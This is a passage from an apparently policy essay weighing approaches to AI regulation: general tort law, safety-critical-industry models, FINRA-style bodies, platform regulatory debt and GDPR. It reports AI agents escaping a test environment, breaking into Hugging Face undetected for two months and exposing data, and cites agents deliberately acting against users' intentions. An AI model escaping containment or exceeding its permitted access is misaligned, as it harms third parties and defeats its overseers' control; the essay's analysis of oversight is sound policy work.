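The dates also give Bradford some support. The GDPR came long after Google and Facebook had become dominant, so it cannot explain why they started in America. The 1995 directive came early enough that it could have played a part, which is why Zarsky's version of the argument is better than the usual complaint about the GDPR.

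Bradford shows that the comparison with Europe cannot prove that digital regulation caused Europe's lag. She does not measure how much each cause contributed, so regulation may still explain part of it. The causes she names also overlap with regulation. The Regulatory Review notes that EU countries often implement common digital rules differently, which adds to the fragmentation she describes. Bradford also concedes that the GDPR's costs fall more heavily on small companies and that digital regulation sometimes impedes innovation.

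Bradford also argues that privacy can reward companies that innovate. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta's share price fell 26 percent in February 2022 after it disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. The example is weak support for regulation, because Bradford says that Apple's privacy practices were partly a deliberate business strategy. Apple was also one of the largest companies in the world, so its success does not address the concern that privacy rules help incumbents.

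### Dickinson's case for general law

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, made the fullest legal argument for restraint in 2026. His *Law Proofing the Future* argues that most of the law needed for AI already exists. People who are harmed can sue for negligence and other civil wrongs under tort law, for fraud, or for breach of contract. These rules apply to what someone did, whatever tool they used.

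False statements by chatbots are his most persuasive example. ChatGPT produced the false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can cover a statement that no person wrote, because it has never required a human author, only that someone published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI developer could therefore be liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of it and kept publishing it.

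Accidents are harder, because nobody may be able to find the mistake inside a neural network. Dickinson points out that courts have faced this problem before. They can impose strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, or presume carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it. Plaintiffs relied on that presumption against Toyota over cars that accelerated suddenly, although their expert could not identify a specific software bug with certainty. Courts could also leave the law unchanged, in which case some victims would get nothing from the developer. Dickinson thinks private insurance is the more efficient remedy for them.

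The history of platforms is not encouraging for this view. Fraud and negligence law existed when Instagram opened in 2010, yet Meta did not settle the states' claims over teenagers until August 2026. Courts and litigants spent years disputing whether Section 230 barred such cases, and lawyers had to develop design claims to get around it. Dickinson can fairly reply that the trouble came from departing from general law, since he criticises Section 230 for giving online companies different rules from everyone else. He and Thierer therefore disagree about the most important early internet statute.

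If Dickinson is right, however, the platform record cannot show that general law would have worked, because general law was never fully tested. Immunity was not the only obstacle, since the Buffalo shooting claims failed on the ordinary ground of foreseeability. If Section 230 does not protect chatbots, general law may reach AI developers sooner than it reached platforms. But someone will still have to be hurt first, and then prove the cause with evidence that the developer mostly holds.

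### Why early statutes might fail

Dickinson also argues that laws about particular technologies tend to do harm of their own. He begins with moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for a public fear that exaggerates a threat to society. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion", and in 1954 a US Senate subcommittee investigated comic books as a cause of juvenile delinquency. Novels and television aroused similar fears. This is a useful warning, but the list consists largely of fears that look foolish now and leaves out justified ones, such as those about tobacco. Past panics can help explain why legislators sometimes act on poor evidence, but the evidence about a particular product still has to be judged separately.

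Dickinson's argument about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much of what a planner would need to know is scattered among individuals and cannot be collected. After decades of research, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. Dickinson doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI, and fears that if they enact a guess, the law will punish anyone who tries something else.

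Large companies can then exploit that ignorance. California's legislators rushed a privacy act through in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative financed by a property developer. They relied partly on language from lobbyists, and the final law contained exceptions that favoured industry. Dickinson concedes that it still gave users meaningful new rights. The example is also evidence against delay, because Google and Facebook were already very large by 2018.

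His best example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers and extended in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet. On a broad reading, an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy could be breaking federal law. Lower courts disagreed about that reading until the Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Congress did legislate early in this case, and the courts took decades to limit the law.

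Dickinson draws the lesson that precise rules go out of date faster than standards such as "reasonable care", which courts can apply to new facts. This seems to leave room for a statutory duty of care on AI developers. Yet he includes Colorado's 2024 AI act, which requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, among the laws that legislators probably knew too little to write wisely. His argument is weakest here, because under such a statute courts would do much the same work that he would leave to them anyway.

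### Mississippi's age checks

Dickinson cites a 2024 Mississippi law to show how new rules can favour large companies. Legislators named it after Walker Montgomery, a 16-year-old who killed himself after scammers on Instagram threatened to release a sexual video of him. The law requires services to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. When the Supreme Court let it take effect in August 2025, Bluesky, a small rival to X, blocked the whole state. Bluesky said the law's costs could "easily overwhelm smaller providers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*. The online journal service Dreamwidth also blocked users there, and the social network Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

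Later events complicate the example. Bluesky returned on December 8, 2025, for adults who verified their age through an outside service. By then the largest platforms, including Instagram, had still not introduced the required checks, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*. Any advantage the large companies had therefore came from being better able to risk ignoring the law while a lawsuit continued, rather than from absorbing a cost that small companies could not afford. They may also have expected to win the lawsuit, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written that the law was probably unconstitutional.

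The wording of the law mattered too. Bluesky already complied with Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires age checks only for sensitive or adult content, and it agreed to follow laws in South Dakota and Wyoming, as EFF (2025) reported. Mississippi required age checks for everyone and, according to Bluesky, a continuing record of which users were children. The episode is good evidence that a badly designed rule can drive out small services, which is a reason to exempt small AI companies from costly duties. But it is poor evidence about early regulation, because Mississippi acted some 20 years after social media became popular and in response to a death.

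### If platforms did serious harm

If advocates of restraint concede that platforms did serious harm, the appeal to moral panic loses most of its force, at least as an account of social media. ITIF's point about conflicting goals does too, because few people would defend hiding research on teenagers' mental health. The concession doesn't affect the arguments about foresight, capture and outdated rules, which concern legislators' ability to write good laws. Thierer could also say that harm by platforms proves nothing about AI developers, who should start with the same presumption of innocence.

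The remaining argument is strong against some kinds of proactive regulation, such as licences and detailed rules about how a model must work, but much weaker against disclosure duties like those in the California report. ITIF's advice to identify specific harms first is hard to follow without the information those duties would produce.

Advocates of restraint differ on whether catastrophic risk should be an exception. ITIF's rebuttal does not discuss it separately from other harms. Thierer rejects policy based on worst-case hypotheticals, but a news item republished as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* says his default holds unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". Dickinson makes no exception in his conclusion. He writes that past policymakers "imagined catastrophe" but adaptation followed, and he wants legal responses to come after harm.

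His history cannot support a rule that broad. Novels and comic books could not kill thousands of people, and a lawsuit is little use after a disaster if the victims are dead or the damages exceed everything the developer owns. Thierer's exception is easier to defend, but it depends on someone showing that a threat is concrete and near. If the government bears the burden of proof while developers hold most of the evidence, officials may be unable to use the exception until the harm has happened.

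## The case for using safety-critical industries as the model instead

Thierer would let governments act early against a concrete, near-term threat. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks frontier AI already poses one, and he looks to safety-critical industries rather than social media law for the remedy. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted the US government to treat frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers.

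### Why Amodei stopped waiting

Amodei used to agree with much of the case for restraint about when to regulate. In 2023 and 2024 he expected that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Like Dickinson, he cites Hayek on the limits of what regulators know, and he learned the same lesson from Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. He found that requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the work, while a fixed list missed some of the biggest risks. Because a statute is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, Anthropic backed transparency laws first, hoping they would produce the evidence for more precise rules.

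Amodei says that evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he thinks showed frontier AI could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. This argument does not depend on whether earlier rules would have improved Facebook, which is the weakest premise in the case built on social media. It depends on how well AI developers understand their models and on forecasts about future ones.

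By November, Amodei wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part federal law that would apply only to frontier developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe the proposal in detail.

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
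2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
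5. An agency could stop developers from training or deploying models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose the levels.

### Harm before release

Amodei's comparison relies on several differences between frontier AI and social media. Harm from a feed builds up over years, and researchers can study it as it happens, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease could do most of its damage before anyone had time to respond. The danger comes from what the model can do, whatever product a company builds around it, so a two-hour usage limit for teenagers would not reduce a model's ability to break into a computer network. A capable model can also do damage inside the company that made it, before any consumer uses it.

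That last possibility became real in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most powerful AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI technology. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through various systems for two months without anyone realising, and had exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

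Rules that begin when a product reaches consumers would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Most platform law protects a service's users, and Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it. The company could presumably sue, which is the remedy Dickinson prefers, and that may be enough for minor damage.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident shows that containment can fail unnoticed, but the scale of the next failure is a forecast. His claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI is better supported. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already documented 44 cases in which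 AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in a report on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### How drug approval works

Amodei models his regulator on aviation, but drug approval shows more clearly who has to prove what. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at several points.

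1. Before it tests the drug on people, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials. It may start after 30 days unless the agency objects.
2. The company then runs trials, usually in three phases. The first looks for safe doses in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.
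3. The company applies for approval. It has to show that the drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. FDA staff review the data, typically for six to ten months, and the company cannot sell the drug until they approve it.
4. After approval, the company reports side effects. The FDA can demand more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

Amodei puts the typical length of the whole process at seven to eight years.

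Drug regulation also followed harm. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Companies did not have to prove that drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Drug law is therefore a good precedent for how to design proactive regulation but a poor one for adopting it before a disaster. Advocates of the safety model therefore also need to argue that the first AI disaster could be too large to learn from in the same way.

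### Which steps an AI model could follow

Amodei's November plan includes a close equivalent of the notice that a drug company gives before testing on people. The FDA controls experiments because they can hurt people, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to control the internal use of AI models on the same grounds. Amodei's June plan focused on deployment and would have caught less.

Clinical trials are much harder to copy. A trial tests one drug at a known dose for a particular disease, and statisticians can work out how many patients it needs. A general-purpose model has no single use. Testers often try to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, but a more skilled user may bring that ability out later. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models become too capable for the tests, nobody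 reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after it is examined.

Drug regulators also weigh harm against benefit. The FDA approves cancer treatments whose side effects would be unacceptable in a cold remedy. The proposals for AI mostly cover testing for danger, so a regulator would have no agreed way to decide how much cyber risk to accept from a model that also speeds up medical research.

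The burden of proof is different too. An unapproved drug stays off the market while the FDA has doubts. Under Amodei's June proposal, an outside organisation would test the model and the government could block it after finding an unacceptable risk, so a model whose safety was in doubt would probably still be released. The bill Anthropic was circulating in October would make blocking a model harder still. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, officials would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and could do so only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Thierer's complaint about the burden of proof does not really apply to a scheme like this.

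Reporting after release is the easiest step to transfer. Developers can report incidents as drug companies report side effects, and they can withdraw a model from their own servers, although nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Investigation is harder to transfer. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates plane crashes, and the airline does not set the terms. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the terms itself. It let researchers from METR and another nonprofit into its offices for a few days and limited METR's inquiry to one week of a two-month episode. METR wants independent experts to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

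Few people want to copy the timetable, since a seven-year review would outlast many generations of models. In the same June essay, Amodei complains that the FDA will become backlogged when AI produces more candidate drugs. He wants quicker drug approval and new controls on AI itself, because he thinks AI's risks will appear faster than regulators are used to.

Aviation also shows how much an approval system depends on the regulator's independence. The FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI agency would be at least as tempted to rely on the companies, because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

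### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and fines them. He accepts that the industry would supply much of the money and expertise. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests and exempt all other models. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei instead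 wanted a federal agency with the power to block models from the start.

Hassabis's plan was easier for the industry and the Trump administration to accept. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that even David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and an opponent of licensing, thought it had merit. FINRA's record is less encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, while a consultancy that works with securities litigators found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

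The more basic difficulty is that FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and brokers also face prosecution under securities law. A developer that disliked a voluntary AI body could leave. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, which may explain why the administration was reportedly considering it as the overseer for AI. But the SEC's expertise is in finance, and Congress would probably have to pass a law before the new body could compel anyone. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

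Nguyen and colleagues would keep the general idea but change who pays for what. They compare developers funding their own evaluators to companies paying agencies to rate their bonds, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their proposal, only non-industry money would fund the writing of standards, developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit to funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

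### Everyday harms, weak tests and large companies

Amodei's June list of risks covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to stop eating could pass every test for these risks, and the tests would not show how a contractor treats data labelers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

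Amodei answers that his law would add to other protections. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. However, Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports strict frontier rules, is open to federal preemption on child safety and deepfakes, where platform law has the most to offer. The objection is also stronger against these proposals than against the rules for safety-critical industries, since the FDA looks at nausea and misleading labels as well as drugs that might kill thousands.

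The tests are still immature, which is a serious argument against a pass-or-fail approval system now. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving frontier models before release, listed several measures that governments should pursue first. Hassabis would wait until the tests work before making them binding. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and say plainly that early findings are provisional. Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough, because a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Embedded evaluators would make that harder, but he says developers have not yet given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Incident reports and inspections are easier to defend, since neither needs a reliable test score.

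Sacks's objection is about cost and competition. According to Fortune (2026), he called a federal agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China carried on without such limits. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both Amodei and Hassabis would exempt companies below the frontier, and Hassabis's rules could cover foreign models offered in the United States. Amodei would also tighten controls on selling chips to China. But a small company that reached the frontier would lose its exemption and face the full cost of compliance at once, while its rivals already had the staff for it. Small drug companies face a similar problem, and many license their products to large ones that can pay for the final trials.

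Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was leading the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless developer could endanger everyone. His commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else set the thresholds, though it does not make his reasoning wrong.

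## The case for fixing the gaps in platform law first

If AI companies should not set their own limits, a public body has to. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the United States has no body ready to do it, because Congress never wrote general rules on privacy, competition and transparency for the platforms that came before AI. Asad Ramzanali was chief of staff at the White House science office and now directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Anna Lenhart is a policy fellow at George Washington University.

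### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart say that a government runs up "regulatory debt" when it handles a new technology with laws meant for other industries and purposes. The idea comes from "technical debt" in programming, which is the extra work created later by shortcuts that engineers take to ship software on time. Ward Cunningham, who coined that phrase in 1992, warned that each feature added to messy code takes more work than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild the foundation.

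The gaps in platform law affect AI through its supply chain. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, using cloud companies' computers, and they reach the public through search engines, browsers and app stores. A law covering a few frontier developers would not change those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that such a law "may be necessary today", but expect it to leave most of the problem unaddressed.

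Those who would fix platform law first regard most recent measures as patches. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. In their view, state frontier laws and Hassabis's plan for a FINRA-style body are also patches, because each assumes a working regulatory system that does not exist.

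### The privacy law that stopped at the government

Their best evidence is about 50 years old. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed putting federal records into one database, and the plan died after lawmakers and experts warned about privacy. In 1973 an advisory committee at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated systems of personal data, including those of private companies. The code had five principles:

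- No organisation may keep a secret system of personal records.
- People can find out what a record contains and how the organisation uses it.
- People can stop an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without consent.
- People can correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

The committee also wanted criminal penalties and a right for individuals to sue, which Congress is still arguing about.

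According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), the original Senate bill would have applied these ideas to every organisation that kept personal records, public or private, under a strong regulator. The committee cut the bill back mainly to federal systems and told a new commission to study the rest, although the American Civil Liberties Union had pointed out that the five largest credit-reporting companies held files on 54 million people. The final Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies and set up only a temporary commission to study private companies.

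That commission made 162 recommendations in July 1977, including a permanent privacy body and rules for credit, banking, insurance and medical records, according to *Personal Privacy Protection*, a history for Congress (Relyea, 2001). Members of Congress introduced some 200 bills based on them. Opponents blocked the main effort, on insurance and medical records, and a package from President Jimmy Carter lapsed after he lost the 1980 election. Congress passed narrow laws instead. A 1978 law limited federal agencies' access to bank records, but not what banks could do with them. A 1988 law protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee.

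Ramzanali and Lenhart connect the gap to the enthusiasm for deregulation that began under Carter. But the Senate committee dropped private companies in 1974, more than two years before he took office, so deregulation can explain only the later failures.

From the mid-1990s the FTC filled the gap with its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Deception cases mostly catch companies that break their own promises, so they rarely reach a company that promises little. Under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency from 2021 to January 2025, the FTC relied more on its broader power over unfairness (Swift, 2025). In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to review its earlier orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Holland & Knight, *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). By April 2026 the five-seat commission had only two members. Its chairman,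 Andrew Ferguson, told senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). He also asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026, *FTC Oversight Hearing*). The FTC's changes of direction are good evidence that a general power cannot replace a statute.

The 1974 decision also bears on when to legislate. Alan Westin, who directed a National Academy of Sciences study of computer databanks, reported in 1972 that computers had not yet created the new surveillance powers that some people predicted. Two years later he still urged Congress to act at once, because large data systems would be extremely costly to change once organisations had built them. Congress chose to study private companies first, much as ITIF now wants the government to identify AI's specific harms before legislating. The study produced plenty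 of information but did not lead to a general law. However, Europe's experience with its 1995 directive makes it doubtful whether such a law would have restrained Facebook.

### The competition argument

Lina Khan made a related argument about market power in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (2023), written while she chaired the FTC. She drew much the same warning as Sanders and Schneier from the "Web 2.0" era of the mid-2000s, when companies such as Facebook and Google grew dominant, and stressed that such companies had bought or shut out rivals. She feared that the few companies controlling cloud computing and large stores of data would use them to exclude competitors in AI. She found hope in two older examples. IBM, under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, began selling software separately from its computers, which helped create an independent software industry. Government action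 also made AT&T open its patents to other companies.

Both cases involved ordinary antitrust law, and Khan wrote that the FTC already had the jurisdiction it needed for AI. Her essay is therefore a better argument for vigorous enforcement than for new legislation. A critic at Truth on the Market (2023) complained of finding neither the regulatory problem nor the "here's how" in the essay.

CSIS is less confident about existing powers. To block a merger, the government need only show that it may substantially lessen competition, yet in 2023 the FTC failed to stop either Meta from buying Within, a virtual-reality startup, or Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. CSIS concluded that Congress must either accept a mixed record or make such cases easier to win. The record has stayed mixed. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in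 search, and the 2025 remedy also barred exclusive contracts for its Gemini app. Two months later, another judge rejected the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Google order shows that antitrust law can reach AI products, but it came almost five years after the government sued.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws its lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained Section 230. Without trying to predict which technology would win, Congress told the FCC to find chokepoints, such as the local phone line into each home, and stop their owners from using them to block competitors. For AI, Brookings identifies possible chokepoints in chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It proposes that companies controlling essential inputs should first have to offer them on fair and non-discriminatory terms. An expert agency would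 then handle safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

Brookings insists on that order because nobody can audit a system they cannot access. But a regulator can have access without competitors getting it too. The FDA examines a drug company's unpublished data without making the company sell its formula to rivals, and an AI regulator could similarly test a model without making the developer open it to competitors.

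The 1996 Act is also a discouraging precedent for this remedy. The FCC took more than 100 actions to carry it out, yet Brookings concedes that "scale won". Mergers reunited much of the old AT&T, and a couple of national companies absorbed most local cable operators. The Act is an imperfect test because it also relaxed limits on radio ownership, but it suggests that an early law and an expert agency may fail to keep a market competitive.

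### Is AI concentrating like the platforms did?

The market for models is not much like the one for social media. Chatbot users can switch without persuading friends to follow, though they lose some saved history. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta offer competing models, and anyone can download some capable models and run them independently. Brookings expects this competition to reduce profits on models and push companies towards applications, where they can lock customers in.

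The surrounding markets look more familiar. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and Anthropic's largest investors, suppliers and customers include big technology companies. Google can put Gemini into Gmail and Docs, and Microsoft builds ChatGPT into its own products. A small company can save money with a downloadable model but still needs computers to run it and a way to reach customers. Khan's worry about control of inputs therefore fits the AI industry of 2026 better than the fear of one dominant chatbot. That worry supports rules on cloud contracts, default settings and bundling more than breaking up AI developers.

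Competition can also conflict with safety. A new developer may lower prices, but it is one more company for a safety regulator to watch. Brookings would make access subject to safety and national security but does not explain how to settle such conflicts.

### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. The idea has a long history. Their *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 proposals, including a data protection board from 1991, a Federal Search Commission from 2008 and an "FDA for Algorithms" from 2016.

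One reason to combine privacy and antitrust enforcement in a single agency is that their aims can conflict. Making Google share search data with rivals could help competition but also spread users' personal information. Separate agencies might give Google opposite orders, while a single agency would have to choose between the two aims.

Another reason is that existing agencies know too little. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026), a report supported by a Georgetown University programme, finds that they lack the authority to inspect opaque systems. This gap matters more to frontier safety than the missing privacy law. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators needed access to the models and records, which a law on data brokers would not have given them.

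The law also has an old gap in liability for insecure software. CSIS cited two legal scholars, Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, who had found no court ruling that a software engineer's failure to make reasonably secure software was professional negligence. That weakens the basis for Dickinson's confidence that general law can handle AI.

A single agency would also be a single target for political pressure, because a president who controlled it could weaken privacy, competition and safety enforcement together. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, supports an AI commission, preferably with five members and independent of the president. But he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it independent, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected that status for most agencies. A president could promise not to dismiss members without cause, but nobody could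 enforce the promise. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The FTC's recent history makes presidential control a serious concern.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that AI is not one industry and that using a model to read medical scans raises different questions from other uses. This is a good reason to leave medical AI with the FDA, but frontier developers have no equivalent regulator. *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) leaves open where to draw the agency's boundaries, how to fund it, and how to keep industry from capturing it.

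### If Congress can pass only one bill

Bills to create such agencies have a poor record. Members of Congress have introduced the Online Privacy Act in four successive Congresses since 2019, but it has never passed. Ramzanali told the Roosevelt Institute, in *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), that several bills he had helped write won praise but never became law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, notes that any AI law from the new Congress must survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation. The White House's framework opposes a new AI rulemaking body. An expert agency is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless two-thirds of both houses support it. Even then, it would need time to hire staff; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010.

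If Amodei is even roughly right about how soon AI agents could do severe damage, a legislator who waits for the agency will leave the most urgent risk unaddressed. Ramzanali and Lenhart do not recommend waiting. They want any AI law to also "start paying down regulatory debt," but they do not say which gap to close first. A privacy law would help people whose chatbot conversations are valuable to advertisers, but would do little about a model that attacks other companies' computers. A frontier safety law would address those attacks but do little for privacy. Someone who expects severe, irreversible harm soon should put frontier safety first, while someone who doubts that forecast has a good case for starting with privacy.

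Regulatory debt is a better guide to what that first bill should contain. Cunningham's shortcuts become harder to fix once engineers build on top of them, and laws become harder to change once companies depend on their protection, as they do with Section 230. A frontier bill that overrides state laws or shields developers from lawsuits would create the same problem. Requiring developers to report incidents or admit inspectors would not, because Congress could later move enforcement of those duties to a new agency, as it did when it gave the consumer finance bureau powers that had belonged to seven older agencies.

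A narrow first bill could still weaken the pressure for a second. That may have happened after 1974, although a senator who insisted on covering private companies then might have ended up with no law at all. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) suggests avoiding the choice by having Congress immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies while a bipartisan commission works on the broader design. One of its precedents is the September 11 commission, which reported in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December. But that commission was investigating an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people. The privacy commission of 1977 did not follow a disaster, and Congress enacted little of what it recommended.

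## Do the rules on personal data fit AI developers?

The US Congress has never passed a general privacy law, but the EU has one, the GDPR, so Europe's experience can show whether the lessons of platform regulation apply to AI developers. The GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the EU. Legislators wrote it for organisations of every kind, but several of its largest fines have gone to platforms. Italy's regulator applied it to ChatGPT four months after the chatbot's release.

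### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained Facebook data on up to 87 million people. About 270,000 of them had installed a personality-quiz app built by an academic, Aleksandr Kogan. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends. Facebook had learned of the transfer in 2015 and accepted assurances that the data had been deleted.

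The GDPR took effect two months after the Cambridge Analytica disclosure, too late to apply. In the United States, the FTC could fine Facebook because the company had broken a 2012 consent order. In July 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order requiring Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch. The states' Cambridge Analytica claims were not settled until August 2026, when Meta set aside $459 million for them as part of its settlement over teenagers, according to Outlook India (2026).

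Cambridge Analytica misused personal records that passed from one company to another. Most of the GDPR's duties are written for companies that can find, correct and delete such records. AI developers hold personal records too, in the text they scrape from the web and in their users' chats. But they also train models that can reproduce facts about people without storing those facts as database entries.

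### Lawful basis

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent suits a social network, which can ask each user. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta's interest in financing Facebook did not justify personalised advertising without consent.

A developer that scrapes the web has nobody to ask. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers consent impractical for scraping. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, it adds that people who post on a public page have not thereby agreed to let anyone scrape it. Developers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

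1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative.
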